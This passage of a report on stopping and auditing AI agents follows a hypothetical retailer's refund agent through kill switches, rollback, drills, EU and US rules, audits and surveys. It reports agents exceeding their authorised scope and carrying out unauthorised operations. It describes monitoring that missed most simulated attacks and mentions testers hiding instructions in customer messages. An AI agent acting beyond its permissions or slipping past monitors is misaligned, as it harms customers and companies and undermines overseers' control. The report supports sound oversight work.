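| Stop | No refunds by the agent | A refund above $200 goes out unapproved |

A throttle reduces the first factor in the exposure formula, which gives people time to work on the others. If software automatically slows the faster agent after 20 seconds, from 50 actions a second to one, the agent will have taken 4,580 actions by the end of the hour instead of 180,000.

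When a system takes 50 actions a second, only an automatic trigger can respond in time, and not every product has one. Okta's kill switch is entirely manual, and Okta advises customers who need a fast response to set up their own alerts and written procedures. OpenAI's guide would limit automatic responses to narrow actions that the company has approved in advance, and leave ambiguous incidents to people.

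This suggests matching the response to the strength of the evidence. A mistaken throttle makes some customers wait, so the retailer can trigger it on a weak signal. A full stop should be automatic only when the evidence leaves little doubt. An unapproved refund above $200 meets that standard because it means the payment check has failed. A trigger that is too sensitive also lets outsiders shut the service down, for example by sending the same photo from two accounts.

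No trigger responds to a fault that monitoring misses. Anthropic tested its monitoring against 40 simulated attacks, ten times each. According to Axios, the monitoring missed half of the attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight of the 40 in all ten. Those attacks were designed to be hard to detect, but gradual faults can be hard to detect too. Meghji considers the worst case to be a model that makes thousands of slightly wrong decisions a day for months, and a faster kill switch would not help with that.

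### One button or a sequence

A single emergency stop has the advantage that staff can use it without diagnosing the fault. Knight's staff could have disconnected the system without knowing which server was at fault. With graduated controls, someone must choose the right level under pressure and may choose one that is too mild.

Perez compares this kind of stop to the button beside an escalator, which anyone may press and whose purpose is obvious. But permission to press a button does not seem to be enough if nobody sees pressing it as their job. At a station in Massachusetts in February 2026, riders walked past a man caught in an escalator for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped it, and the man later died.

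Bankers object that a sudden stop can itself do damage. Meghji points out that switching off an AI system in the middle of payments, fraud screening or collections, with no fallback, is an operational incident. If fraud screening stops, the bank must either hold every payment or let them all through unchecked. If a payments agent stops after debiting one account but before crediting another, a customer's money is missing. Perez likewise distinguishes the escalator from a chemical plant, which operators have to shut down in sequence.

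The objection is sound, but it is an argument for a fallback. One button can start a prepared sequence that refuses new work, finishes or reverses the payments already begun, and then cuts off access. The company still has to weigh the harm of stopping against the harm of carrying on. Knight was losing $10 million a minute, so it should have accepted almost any disruption to stop its system. A bank should be much slower to switch off fraud screening before a replacement is running. The retailer can stop its refund agent on modest suspicion, because the main harm is that 40 refunds an hour will be late.

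The fallback needs enough capacity. If a claim takes an employee five minutes, 40 claims an hour take 200 minutes, so the retailer needs four people.

### What can be undone

Stopping an agent does not undo what it has already done. By the time Knight stopped sending orders, it had unintentionally bought about $3.5 billion of some shares and sold $3.15 billion of others, and it still had to close these positions.

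Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort agents' actions into five classes. The examples here apply them to the retailer.

| Class | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Looks up an order | None needed |
| Restorable | Changes a private customer note | Put back a saved copy |
| Compensable | Orders a replacement lamp by mistake | Cancel it for a known fee |
| Hard to recover | Refunds a fraudster | Try to recover the money through the bank |
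| Irreversible | Emails a customer's address to a stranger | None |

Waghmare and Sufi applied these classes to 536 tools that agents use. They rated 203 as having some effect, and 115 of those as irreversible. These are draft labels, and when Sufi reviewed 148 of them with AI assistance, only about half matched. The disagreement was partly about whether to count people outside the company who might have seen the change, since they would still know what they had read after a file was restored.

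Backups suit the restorable class, but restoring one can also erase good work. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, an agent edited a file and another writer then changed it. Restoring the whole saved copy erased the later work every time. A method that merged the versions removed only the agent's edit when the two changes were in separate paragraphs, and left the decision to a person when they were on the same line. If the retailer restored Friday's copy of its order database on Monday, it would lose a weekend of genuine orders, so it should restore only the records that the agent changed.

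A compensating transaction is a new action that offsets an earlier one. In the usual method, described in Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction Pattern*, the system records each step and how to undo it as the work proceeds. If something fails, the system goes back through the completed steps to undo them. Suppose a retailer's agent wrongly orders a replacement lamp, adds $20 of store credit and emails the customer about both. The retailer can cancel the lamp and withdraw the credit, unless the customer has already spent it. It can't withdraw the email, but it can send a correction.

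The order of the steps therefore matters. Enterprise Integration Patterns, a reference site for software designers, recommends leaving the action that is hardest to reverse until last. It also describes splitting an action into a tentative step and a later confirmation. The retailer could do this by holding every refund for 30 minutes before releasing the money. At 40 refunds an hour, about 20 would be waiting at any time, and the employee who stopped the agent on Friday night could cancel all of them. Customers would barely notice the delay, so this may be the retailer's cheapest protection.

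Restarting the agent can cause new errors. If engineers restore it to a state saved before it issued a refund, it has no record of the payment and may pay again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes ACRFence, a system that keeps a separate log of irreversible actions to prevent this. None of the recovery systems the paper compares removes the need to sort out effects that have already reached outside services. *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works on agents.

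### What a drill must test

The retailer has to show that its kill switch, like any other control, works in operation as well as on paper. Sumeet Chabria, a former Bank of America technology executive, told American Banker that a kill switch nobody has tested in production isn't a control. Chabria wants banks to rehearse who has authority to stop a system, what triggers the stop, what the fallback is, and who notifies the regulator and customers.

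People may lack either the authority or the technical means to stop a system. Perez had two language models classify reports of harm from AI and found no stop in about 80% of 1,213 incidents. Where a stop had been possible but absent, cases of economic and informational harm mostly lacked someone with the legal or institutional power to order it, while cases involving agents mostly lacked the technical means. The 80% figure is weak evidence about deployed systems in general, because a system that someone stops in time may never cause a reportable incident.

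For the refund agent, a useful drill would take place at night, with whoever happens to be on duty:

1. Raise a simulated alert without warning, and time how long the employee takes to notice it, decide and cut off access.
2. Check that the employee can stop the agent without first reaching a manager, and that a deputy can do so if the employee is away.
3. Before the stop, put a small test refund in the queue and pass another to a second agent. Afterwards, try the agent's old token. None of the three should produce a payment.
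4. Have employees handle claims at the normal rate for an hour.
5. Reverse one test refund and restore one customer record without losing later changes.
6. Decide who may restart the agent and what evidence they need, then restart it with a low refund limit.

The third step may be inconclusive, because an outside service might not confirm whether it has dropped a request. Zhu and Wang give such cases a separate verdict, "indeterminate", and never treat a timeout as a successful stop. If the payment provider doesn't reply, the retailer should record the drill as inconclusive and ask the provider for a way to check.

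OpenAI advises companies to run drills before giving agents broad autonomy, including drills with a compromised tool and an attempted transfer of sensitive data. For the retailer, the attempted transfer might be an email containing a customer's address to an outside account. Stopping the agent after the email was sent would not undo the disclosure, so the drill should test whether the email gets sent.

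Drills carry risks too. In October 2011, ten months before it lost control of its trading system, Knight ran a disaster-recovery test over a weekend. One trading desk was still using the test data when the market opened on Monday, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight added a check of the test data to its recovery checklist but didn't consider whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

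## What must a company show to regulators and outside auditors?

A company that has rehearsed stopping its agent has evidence that outsiders might ask to see. Who can demand that evidence depends on what the agent decides and where the company does business. AI-specific law requires very little of the company running the refund agent, so most requests for proof will come from auditors, business customers and insurers.

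### The EU's duties for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. The National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples. Refunds for broken lamps fit none of these categories, so the refund agent is probably not high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give examples of systems that are high-risk and systems that are not, but the list is not exhaustive.

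The retailer could cross that line without buying anything new. Suppose it lets the same agent decide which customers may pay for a lamp in instalments. The agent is then assessing people's credit, and these duties would apply to it:

| Duty | Who must act | What the company could show |
|---|---|---|
| Logging (Article 12) | Provider | Events that the system records automatically |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Provider | A working way to override a decision or stop the system |
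| Keeping logs (Articles 19 and 26) | Provider and deployer | Logs going back at least six months |
| Monitoring in use (Article 26) | Deployer | Trained overseers, monitoring results, incident reports |
| Post-market monitoring (Article 72) | Provider | A plan, and performance data over the system's lifetime |

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires logs that help people spot risks, notice substantial modifications and monitor the system. It lists exact fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where logs must identify the people who verified each match. The provider of a credit agent must decide for itself whether to record who approved a loan. The article also doesn't mention protecting logs against editing, so an ordinary, editable log could satisfy it.

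Article 19, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* reproduces, requires providers to keep logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, with a minimum of six months. Deployers have the same duty. A customer who was refused credit in January may complain in September, so a lender should probably keep its logs for longer than the minimum. Each party has to keep only the logs under its own control. If a separate monitoring company stores the logs, the retailer and its vendor should settle in their contract who must keep them.

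*Article 14* comes closest to requiring a kill switch. The people who oversee a system must be able to disregard or reverse its output, and to halt it "in a safe state" with a "stop" button or something similar. A button that closes the agent's conversations but leaves $180 refunds pending at the payment provider would be hard to defend as a safe halt. The article sets no time limit, though, and requires these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate". A regulator could reasonably accept a slower stop for a system that drafts credit decisions than for one that also pays out money.

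*Article 26* requires the deployer to assign people with the competence, training and authority to use the stop button that the provider builds. The deployer must also monitor the system using the provider's instructions, so vague instructions are likely to produce vague monitoring. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. After a serious incident, it must tell the provider immediately, then the authorities. Banks and other financial firms can meet the monitoring duty by following the internal-governance rules they already have under EU financial law.

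*Article 72* requires the provider to keep collecting and analysing data on how its system performs, including, where relevant, how it interacts with other AI systems. Deployers may supply some of that data, which could help the provider link wrong decisions to its own changes to the model.

### When the duties begin

None of these duties binds a company yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, delayed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as credit assessment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. The Act's monitoring duty, Article 72, was not itself delayed, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems were delayed,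 so it presumably starts when the other duties do.

Many systems may remain outside the Act for longer. It will not apply to a high-risk system that was in use before the relevant date unless the system's design later changes significantly. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.) A lender gets this exemption if it puts a credit agent into service on 1 December 2027, but not if it waits two more days. A vendor can even keep selling the same type and model afterwards. For agents, how long the exemption lasts depends largely on whether replacing the underlying model counts as a significant change. If it does, the exemption will rarely last long, because providers replace their models often. If it doesn't, an old agent could stay exempt for years while running on an entirely new model.

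One EU duty already affects the refund agent. The AI Act's transparency rules have applied since 2 August 2026 (Angene, 2026, *Deployer obligations under the AI Act*). The agent has to make clear to customers that they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. The retailer can prove that with a copy of the chat window and the date the notice went live, though neither shows whether refunds are correct.

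### What an EU inspector could ask for

The provider of a credit agent assesses the agent's compliance itself before putting it on sale. Among the stand-alone high-risk uses, outside assessors currently cover only biometric systems, so an independent inspection of a credit agent would usually come from a regulator after the agent is on the market.

The 2026 amendment makes the European Commission's AI Office the regulator when one company develops both the model and the system built on it. If the retailer buys its agent from the company that trained the model, the AI Office supervises that company, and a national authority supervises the retailer as deployer. The AI Office can enter business premises, copy records, question staff, order a company to preserve data, and demand access to an AI system and an explanation of it. It can also bring in independent auditors.

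These powers are much stronger than a private auditor's, because an auditor's client can often limit what the auditor sees. But an order to preserve data is of little use if the retailer never recorded the approver's name.

### US banks and the missing guidance

In April 2026 three American bank regulators jointly replaced the guidance on managing models that banks had followed since 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) mostly concerns banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists other documents the regulators withdrew at the same time, including a 1997 guide to examining credit-scoring models.

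The new guidance leaves out generative and agentic AI. The OCC, which supervises national banks, describes them as "novel and rapidly evolving". Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* points out that other kinds of AI remain covered.

This splits a single system in an odd place. Suppose a bank has its own agent for refunding card fees. A statistical model scores how likely each claim is to be fraudulent, and the agent uses the score to decide whether to pay. The guidance covers the score but not the agent, although the agent is the part that can move money.

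The gap is smaller than it looks. The vendor Roval AI's *SR 26-2 lands* quotes a footnote in the guidance that tells banks to use their own risk management and governance practices to guide controls for anything left out. Banks must still operate safely, manage their suppliers and obey consumer law, whatever technology they use. The guidance also isn't binding, even where it applies. KPMG reports that supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but only when weak risk management is linked to unsafe practices or a breach of law.

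Banks lose a common standard. Two banks could run similar agents, one with tested limits and outside checkpoints and the other with a written policy, and neither would know which its examiner expects. The regulators can fairly reply that detailed rules written in April 2026 might already be out of date. They have said they will request information about generative and agentic AI, which is reasonable but doesn't help a bank with an examination next month.

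Until then, a bank could hold its agents to the standard it applies to its other models. People who did not build the agent would test it before launch and compare its decisions with outcomes afterwards. For the fee-refund agent, the bank could then show the examiner a list of the agent's permissions, the test results, a record of approvals and the latest stop drill.

Lawsuits may put some pressure on banks that examiners don't. An opinion piece in American Banker cites a report that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. The percentage is so large mostly because hardly any company used generative AI in 2021. Still, a bank that has to defend its AI agent in court will need much the same records as it would for an examiner.

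### US federal agencies as a comparison

The US government holds its own agencies to a stricter test than its bank regulators have set for banks. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, a memo from the White House budget office (OMB M-25-21), requires agencies to apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI that could significantly affect the public. The safeguards include testing before deployment, an impact assessment, staff training and monitoring for adverse effects. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put these in place or stop using any system without them.

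The memo does not cover a retailer's refund agent, but it would almost certainly cover an agent that decided whether to pay someone's disability benefit. The agency would need results from pre-launch tests and evidence of monitoring since launch.

The trade publication FedScoop asked 28 agencies whether they had met the deadline. It reports that some had, including NASA, the Labor Department and the Department of Veterans Affairs. Others still had work to finish, and a few appeared to have missed the deadline entirely. Some had reclassified systems so that they no longer counted as high-impact. An agency may reclassify a system because the new label is correct or because that is the easiest way to comply, and an outsider can't tell which without seeing the agency's reasoning. All of these answers came from the agencies themselves. They are evidence that a firm deadline makes agencies act,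 but they don't show that the monitoring works.

An agency could also follow all of the budget office's government-wide AI guidance while its agent exposed people's data in a way the guidance doesn't cover. GAO compared the guidance with ten privacy challenges that experts had identified and found that, as of January 2026, it did not fully address eight of them.

### What a certificate or audit report attests

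Companies that aren't subject to inspection often hire an assessor, usually because business customers ask for proof before they buy. For instance, the vendor that sells the retailer its refund agent might hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and a SOC 2 report, which support quite different claims.

| Scheme | What the assessor inspects | Does anyone test the live agent? | What can still be wrong |
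|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Policies, risk assessments, records and interviews | The standard doesn't require it | A well-run process can produce a bad agent |
| SOC 2 Type 1 | The design of chosen controls on one date | No | A control can stop working the next day |
| SOC 2 Type 2 | Evidence of the same controls over several months | Only where a chosen control involves it | Short failures can fall outside the sample |
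| AIUC-1 | Documents and controls, plus technical tests | Yes, at intervals | The agent may have changed since the last test |

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to manage its AI. To certify a company, an auditor first reviews its documents, then visits to check that people follow them. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year. The standard includes controls for monitoring AI systems and keeping event logs, and the company states in writing which controls it applies and why it leaves out any others.

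For the refund agent, the auditor might ask for the risk assessment, the name of the person responsible, the monitoring procedure and the minutes of a meeting that reviewed the monitoring results. These could all be in order even if the agent accepts faked photos, because the certificate covers the management and not the product. The certificate may also cover only one department or product line, so the retailer should read its scope and the statement of controls before relying on it.

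A SOC 2 report contains an accounting firm's opinion on a service provider's controls, based on criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they operated effectively over a period, commonly three to twelve months, and lists the auditor's tests and any exceptions.

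Suppose the vendor runs the check that holds refunds above $200 for approval, and an update disconnects it from March until June. A Type 1 report dated 15 February describes the check as well designed, which remains true while it is disconnected. A Type 2 report covering January to June should expose the failure. The agent makes about 48 refunds above $200 a day, and half of those in the period went out while the check was disconnected, so a random sample of 25 is almost certain to include at least one without approval.

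A short failure is much easier to miss. If the check is down for two days out of 181, about 96 refunds go out unapproved, but a random sample of 25 refunds has only a 24% chance of including any of them (1 − (179/181)^25). If the sample includes none, the auditor could truthfully report no exceptions.

Auditors also sometimes test an automated control just once, then check that nobody changed the software without authorisation. This is sensible for a program that compares an amount with $200, because it gives the same answer every time. But a model that judges whether a photo is genuine can give different answers for the same photo, and its supplier can update it outside the vendor's own change process. A single successful test is therefore almost no evidence that such a control works, and the auditor needs a sample large enough to estimate an error rate.

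A buyer should check three parts of a SOC 2 report. The first is the choice of criteria. Only security is compulsory. Processing integrity, which covers whether the system processes transactions completely and accurately, is optional, so a security-only report on the refund agent could report no problems even if a tenth of its refunds were wrong. The second is the list of suppliers the report excludes, which may include the company that runs the model. The third is the list of controls the vendor assumes its customers operate. If the vendor expects the retailer to restrict access to the payment key, and the marketing department has borrowed that key, the vendor's clean report does not protect the retailer.

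### Schemes written for agents

Newer schemes try to assess what agents do. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that also offers insurance for AI agents, introduced AIUC-1 in 2025. The scheme combines a review of the audited company's controls with technical tests of its agent at least every three months. For the refund agent, testers might send faked photos, hide instructions in a customer's message, or try to split a large refund into small ones.

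Tests in which someone outside the company tries to make the agent fail give better evidence about its behaviour than an ISO certificate or a typical SOC 2 report. But the refund agent handles about 87,000 refunds in three months, and its model might change the day after a test. The tests also cover only the configuration that the vendor submitted, so they no longer apply if the retailer raises the limit to $500 or connects the customer database. A link to insurance gives the company behind the scheme a reason to care about real losses, though that company also gains from certifying more companies. The best test of the certificate's value would be published loss records for certified and uncertified agents.

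Some new labels don't require an outside assessor. At the first level of the Cloud Security Alliance's STAR for AI programme, companies complete a questionnaire about their own controls. The answers can help buyers decide what to ask, but they are the vendor's own unverified claims.

The toughest examination of the refund agent may come under financial reporting rules that are much older than any law about AI. A retailer listed on a US stock exchange has to maintain controls over its financial reporting, and at most larger companies an outside auditor tests them each year. At $2,400 an hour, the agent pays out about $21 million a year. If that is significant for the retailer's accounts, the auditor can ask for proof that the approval check worked. However, the audit concerns misstated accounts, so the auditor might not object to a refund that the retailer recorded correctly but should never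 have paid.

### What public auditors have found

Findings from people who inspected AI controls are scarce, and most predate agents. In 2022, the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine algorithms used by the Dutch government, and only three met all its basic requirements. Problems in the other six included poor control over performance, possible bias and weak protection against unauthorised access. Nine hand-picked systems are not enough to estimate a failure rate for governments, let alone companies. Some were also far simpler than an AI agent, but simple systems should be easier to control, so the result gives little reason to assume that agents are better controlled.

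A case in New York City suggests that the quality of inspection matters as much as the rule. Since 2023, the city has required employers that use automated hiring tools to commission a yearly independent bias audit and publish a summary. The city department that enforces the law reviewed 32 companies and found one instance of non-compliance. The state comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and reported in December 2025 that they had found at least 17 potential instances. Most concerned whether companies had published what the law requires, which anyone can look into online. Checking whether an AI agent's approval rule was followed for six months is far harder, and a regulator that missed most of the easy cases would be unlikely to do it well.

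## What do surveys say companies have in place?

Outsiders have inspected few companies' AI controls, so most of the evidence on how common they are comes from surveys. In several surveys from 2026, about a third of respondents or fewer said their company could stop an agent automatically or check its authority at the moment it acts. Respondents were describing their own employers, which is weaker evidence than testing the controls would be.

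Most of the figures in this section come from five surveys. Kiteworks' *2026 Data Security and Compliance Risk* (2026) covers the widest range of controls. Mascellino's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (2026) reports on a survey by the research firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA). ISACA (2026) polled people who work in auditing, security and related fields. Grant Thornton's *2026 AI Impact Survey Report* (2026) surveyed senior executives. Pogorelec's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026) describes a survey of managers by the research firm Vanson Bourne.

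| Survey | Sponsor | Who answered | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiteworks | Kiteworks, which sells data-security software | 459 security, compliance and IT professionals, mostly at organisations with 1,000 or more employees | April to June 2026 |
| EMA | Cequence, which sells security for AI agents | 202 IT and security leaders at organisations with 1,000 or more employees | Reported September 2026 |
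| ISACA | ISACA | Over 3,400 professionals in auditing, governance, security and privacy | Reported spring 2026 |
| Grant Thornton | Grant Thornton, which sells advisory services | 950 senior leaders in ten industries | February and March 2026 |
| Vanson Bourne | None named | 3,600 managers at companies with revenue above $500 million | Reported November 2026 |

### Monitoring and authorisation

In EMA's survey, 47% of respondents lacked a reliable inventory of their agents. The Paypers reports that 82% of enterprises in a Cloud Security Alliance survey had unknown agents in their environments. The two surveys asked different questions, and a retailer that discovered three unlisted agents and added them to its inventory would count among the 82% even though its inventory had just improved.

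In a Kiteworks survey on how companies monitor the AI systems they know about, 31% of respondents said their organisation checks the systems' behaviour for anomalies, and 37% said it has real-time alerts for unusual access to data. The survey also found that 33% said their organisation sends its AI access logs to a central monitoring platform, but only 29% said it generates such logs, so the two figures can't both be right. Kiteworks notes the problem and suggests that some respondents described what their organisation intended to do. If so, other answers may also describe intentions.

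Salt Security, another security vendor, reports that only 12.5% fully track what their agents do (in Radar Digital's *Only 17.5% can stop AI agents, survey says*). Full tracking is a strict standard, so the retailer would have to say no if it recorded every refund but not the attempts that the payment system blocked.

In EMA's survey, 34.2% of respondents said they check whether an agent is authorised at the moment it acts, which is the job of an enforcement point. The others rely on standing permissions, periodic reviews or inherited access. A smaller share of respondents in Kiteworks' survey, 26%, said they use purpose binding, which restricts agents to authorised tasks and data.

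EMA also asked about confidence and practice separately. Some 94% of respondents were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 32.7% gave agents the least privilege necessary. At least 61% were therefore confident without following the practice that would justify it, which is a strong reason not to treat confidence as evidence of a control.

Some companies also have rules that they don't consistently enforce. In the same EMA survey, 54.5% required every agent to have its own identity and enforced the requirement, while 32.2% had the requirement but did not enforce it consistently. If EMA had asked only whether companies required unique identities, about 87% would have said yes.

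Survey results on human approval also look contradictory. In ISACA's poll, 36% said people approve most AI actions before they take effect. Another 26% said people review selected decisions or patterns afterwards, 11% said people step in only when alerted, and 20% didn't know. Dynatrace, which sells monitoring software, reports that humans verify 69% of agents' decisions.

The ISACA and Dynatrace findings could both be true. ISACA counted respondents who said people approve most actions beforehand, while Dynatrace estimated the share of decisions that people verify, which they can do afterward. At the retailer, a supervisor approves refunds above $200 in advance, and these make up 5% of all refunds. If an employee also reads the nightly comparison of refunds against orders, the retailer could honestly report that people verify every refund.

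More than half of the managers in Vanson Bourne's survey said that the AI their teams use can act within set rules without routine review, or finish whole processes without anyone's approval. Grant Thornton found that only 5% of organisations let agents carry out high-stakes decisions without human review. These findings are compatible, because an agent can act alone on some decisions and need a person for others. The refund agent, for example, handles refunds of up to $200 alone and needs an employee for larger ones. *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key* (Salivio, 2026) reports that a Stack Overflow survey of 1,100 developers and other technology workers also found that most organisations still limit their agents' autonomy.

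Vanson Bourne's best-known figure is that 87% of managers think their organisation needs a better way to approve, monitor and control AI. This measures dissatisfaction, which a manager at a well-controlled company could easily share. The same percentage wanted AI projects authorised faster. At companies with revenue between $500 million and $5 billion, 90% of managers saw a need for better control, compared with 70% at larger companies. These figures average 87% only if about 85% of respondents came from the smaller companies, so the overall figure is a poor guide to the larger ones.

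### Audit records

Kiteworks reports two different figures for the share of organisations that can produce a complete record of their AI systems' data access within one business day. The report's summary gives 27%, but a later chart gives a total of 50%, made up of 17% that can do it within an hour and another 33% within the day. In the same chart, 40% would need up to a week and 10% couldn't do it at all.

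A difference in who was counted doesn't seem to explain the gap between the two totals, because the 17% appears in both places. Kiteworks repeats both totals elsewhere in the report without reconciling them. Readers can conclude only that somewhere between a quarter and a half of its respondents think they could produce the record in a day.

EMA's result is closer to the higher figure. Just over 46% of its respondents said they could not easily supply a full audit trail of what one agent had done in the past 30 days, which leaves up to 54% who could. But EMA asked for less than Kiteworks, which asked about AI systems generally. For EMA, the retailer would need a trail of the refund agent's roughly 28,800 refunds, all from one known system, while for Kiteworks it would also have to find the records of the marketing department's agent. "Easily" is also vague, so two companies that each need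 a day to assemble the trail might answer differently.

A company that can produce a record may still be unable to prove that it is genuine. Only 33% of Kiteworks' respondents have tamper-evident audit trails, so some of the companies that can answer within a day would probably hand over a log that their own staff could have edited. And 74% cannot log which version of a model produced a given output, so a retailer among them would struggle to show whether a provider's update caused a rise in wrong refunds.

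Grant Thornton asked executives how confident they were that they could pass an independent audit of their AI governance within 90 days, and 78% lacked strong confidence. That group presumably includes people who were fairly confident. Executives also had to imagine what the audit would involve, and one who pictured a review of policies and minutes might reasonably feel more confident than one who pictured testers sending faked photos to an AI agent.

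In Grant Thornton's survey, 74% of respondents at organisations with fully integrated AI felt very confident of passing such an audit, compared with 7% at those still running pilots. Later in its report, Grant Thornton uses these figures to say that the first group is ten times more likely to pass, but the survey did not record whether anyone had passed. The answers to EMA's questions about least privilege show that such confidence may be unreliable.

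The result also depends on which answers the researcher combines. ISACA reports that 43% of its respondents are "completely or fairly confident" that their organisation could investigate a serious AI incident and explain it to leaders or regulators. The figure would be lower if it included only those who were completely confident.

### Stopping an agent

Surveys ask about stopping an agent in so many ways that no two figures measure quite the same ability.

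| What respondents said they had | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| A formal, documented ability to terminate an agent on demand | 30% | Kiteworks |
| An automated mechanism to terminate a misbehaving agent | 21% | Kiteworks |
| Automated detection and containment of an out-of-scope action within minutes | 32.2% | Mascellino |
| The ability to interrupt agents automatically | 17.5% | Radar Digital |
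| Automatic blocking when an agent exceeds its scope | 11% | The Paypers |
| The ability to halt an AI system within 60 minutes | 32% | ISACA |
| A tested plan for responding to AI failures | 20% | Grant Thornton |

Suppose the retailer has written down who may stop the refund agent, and the employee on night duty can block it at the gateway in a minute, but nothing stops it automatically. The retailer would count as well prepared in a survey that asks whether a company has a documented ability to stop an agent or can halt one within an hour, but unprepared in a survey that asks about automatic stops.

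Kiteworks calls both of its measures an "AI kill switch" and gives both 30% and 21% as the share of organisations that have one. According to a note beside one chart, the 30% refers to the documented ability, and the survey measured automatic session termination separately. The 21% may be that second measure, but Kiteworks never says so in the report.

Both numbers understate how common kill switches are among companies that have deployed AI. Kiteworks reports most results as a share of all 459 respondents, but only 64% of their organisations had deployed AI. If organisations without AI had no kill switch for it, then 30% of all respondents is about 47% of those with AI, and 21% is about 33%. Kiteworks makes the same conversion for regular board reports on AI, finding that 46% of organisations with AI have them, compared with 30% of all organisations.

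But some of those kill switches might not work. Among organisations with AI in production, 23% have never tested whether they can terminate an agent.

The Cloud Security Alliance's 11% understates how many companies can stop an agent that exceeds its scope. Another 38% of respondents require a person's approval in that case, and 24% require a log entry. Requiring approval also prevents the action, at least until someone agrees. The retailer holds refunds above $200 for approval, so it would be counted in the 38% and appear to have no block.

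In ISACA's poll, 56% of respondents did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident. Of those who gave a time, 82% said an hour or less. A privacy specialist may not know what the company's engineers can do, so the 56% does not measure how many companies are unable to stop their AI. It still matters if the people on duty don't know. Knight Capital's staff had no guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system, and the system traded for 45 minutes.

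EMA's survey gives the best idea of how long containment takes. It found that 32.2% of respondents could contain an out-of-scope action automatically within minutes, while 54.5% needed hours and manual work. If containment took three hours, the refund agent would issue another 120 refunds, worth up to $24,000, before it stopped.

The figures for automatic stopping, blocking or containment range from 11% to about 32%. Companies that sell security products sponsored several of these surveys, but ISACA does not sell tools for stopping AI systems, and only 32% of its respondents thought they could halt a system within an hour by any means. Most large companies probably still can't stop an AI system automatically, but the surveys are too inconsistent to support a more precise estimate.

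### The headline about banks

Wolters Kluwer, a company that sells compliance products to banks, surveyed 230 US banking professionals in the first half of 2026 and asked in which area of AI-related risk their bank was least prepared. Of the respondents, 34% named kill-switch protocols and 38% named reporting AI failures to regulators. American Banker's headline for the survey, "72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting," uses the sum of these two figures.

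The share of banks without a kill switch could be well above or well below 34%, because bankers could choose only one area as their bank's weakest. A banker whose bank has a tested kill switch might still choose it if everything else is stronger, while one whose bank has neither a kill switch nor a way to report failures could choose only one of the two.

American Banker opens by saying that more than a third of bankers "cannot say with confidence" that they have kill switches, which also goes beyond the survey answers. The answers do show that bankers considered these two areas weaker than the other options. That could help a bank or a regulator set priorities, but it does not measure how many banks could currently stop an AI system.

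### Why incident rates run from 9% to 80%

Surveys also ask how often AI systems have gone wrong, and the answers depend heavily on what counts.

| What counts as an incident | Share reporting one | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Someone manipulated an AI system, for example with hidden instructions | 9% | Kiteworks |
| An agent exceeded its authorised scope | 13% | Kiteworks |
| An agent acted out of scope, with measurable impact | 29% | Mascellino |
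| Agents carried out unauthorised operations, known or suspected | 49.8% | Radar Digital |
| An agent or AI feature passed internal tests, then failed a customer | 61% | VentureBeat |
| Any AI-specific security incident, among organisations with AI | 64% | Kiteworks |
| An agent acted out of scope, including near misses | 65% | Mascellino |
| Any security incident, whether or not it involved AI | 80% | Kiteworks |

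VentureBeat's figure comes from a survey of its own readers and panel members (Plumb, 2026, *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*). Survey wording is also often loose. *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent has gone rogue* (Cawley, 2026) includes a category that one company might apply to a deleted database and another to a rude email.

Kiteworks reports that an agent exceeded its scope at 13% of organisations and EMA reports 65%, but most of the difference comes from what each figure counts. According to TechInformed, 36% of EMA's respondents reported only a near miss, caught before it did material harm, and 29% reported a measurable impact. Kiteworks' 13% is a share of all respondents, including those without AI, and would be about 20% among organisations with AI. The remaining gap, between 20% and 29%, could easily come from differences in wording and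 in who answered. EMA asked about "intended scope" as well as authorised access, which would include a refund agent that pays $180 on a faked photo, a payment it is authorised to make but the retailer didn't intend.

Kiteworks' 80% is the least useful figure for judging AI because it includes ransomware, stolen files and other incidents that may have had nothing to do with AI, even though one summary box calls them "AI-related". The report again supports two different rates for AI-specific incidents. If 64% of organisations have AI and 64% of those had an incident, the overall rate is 41%. But in a chart of AI-related incidents, only 22% of respondents reported none, which implies a rate of up to 78%.

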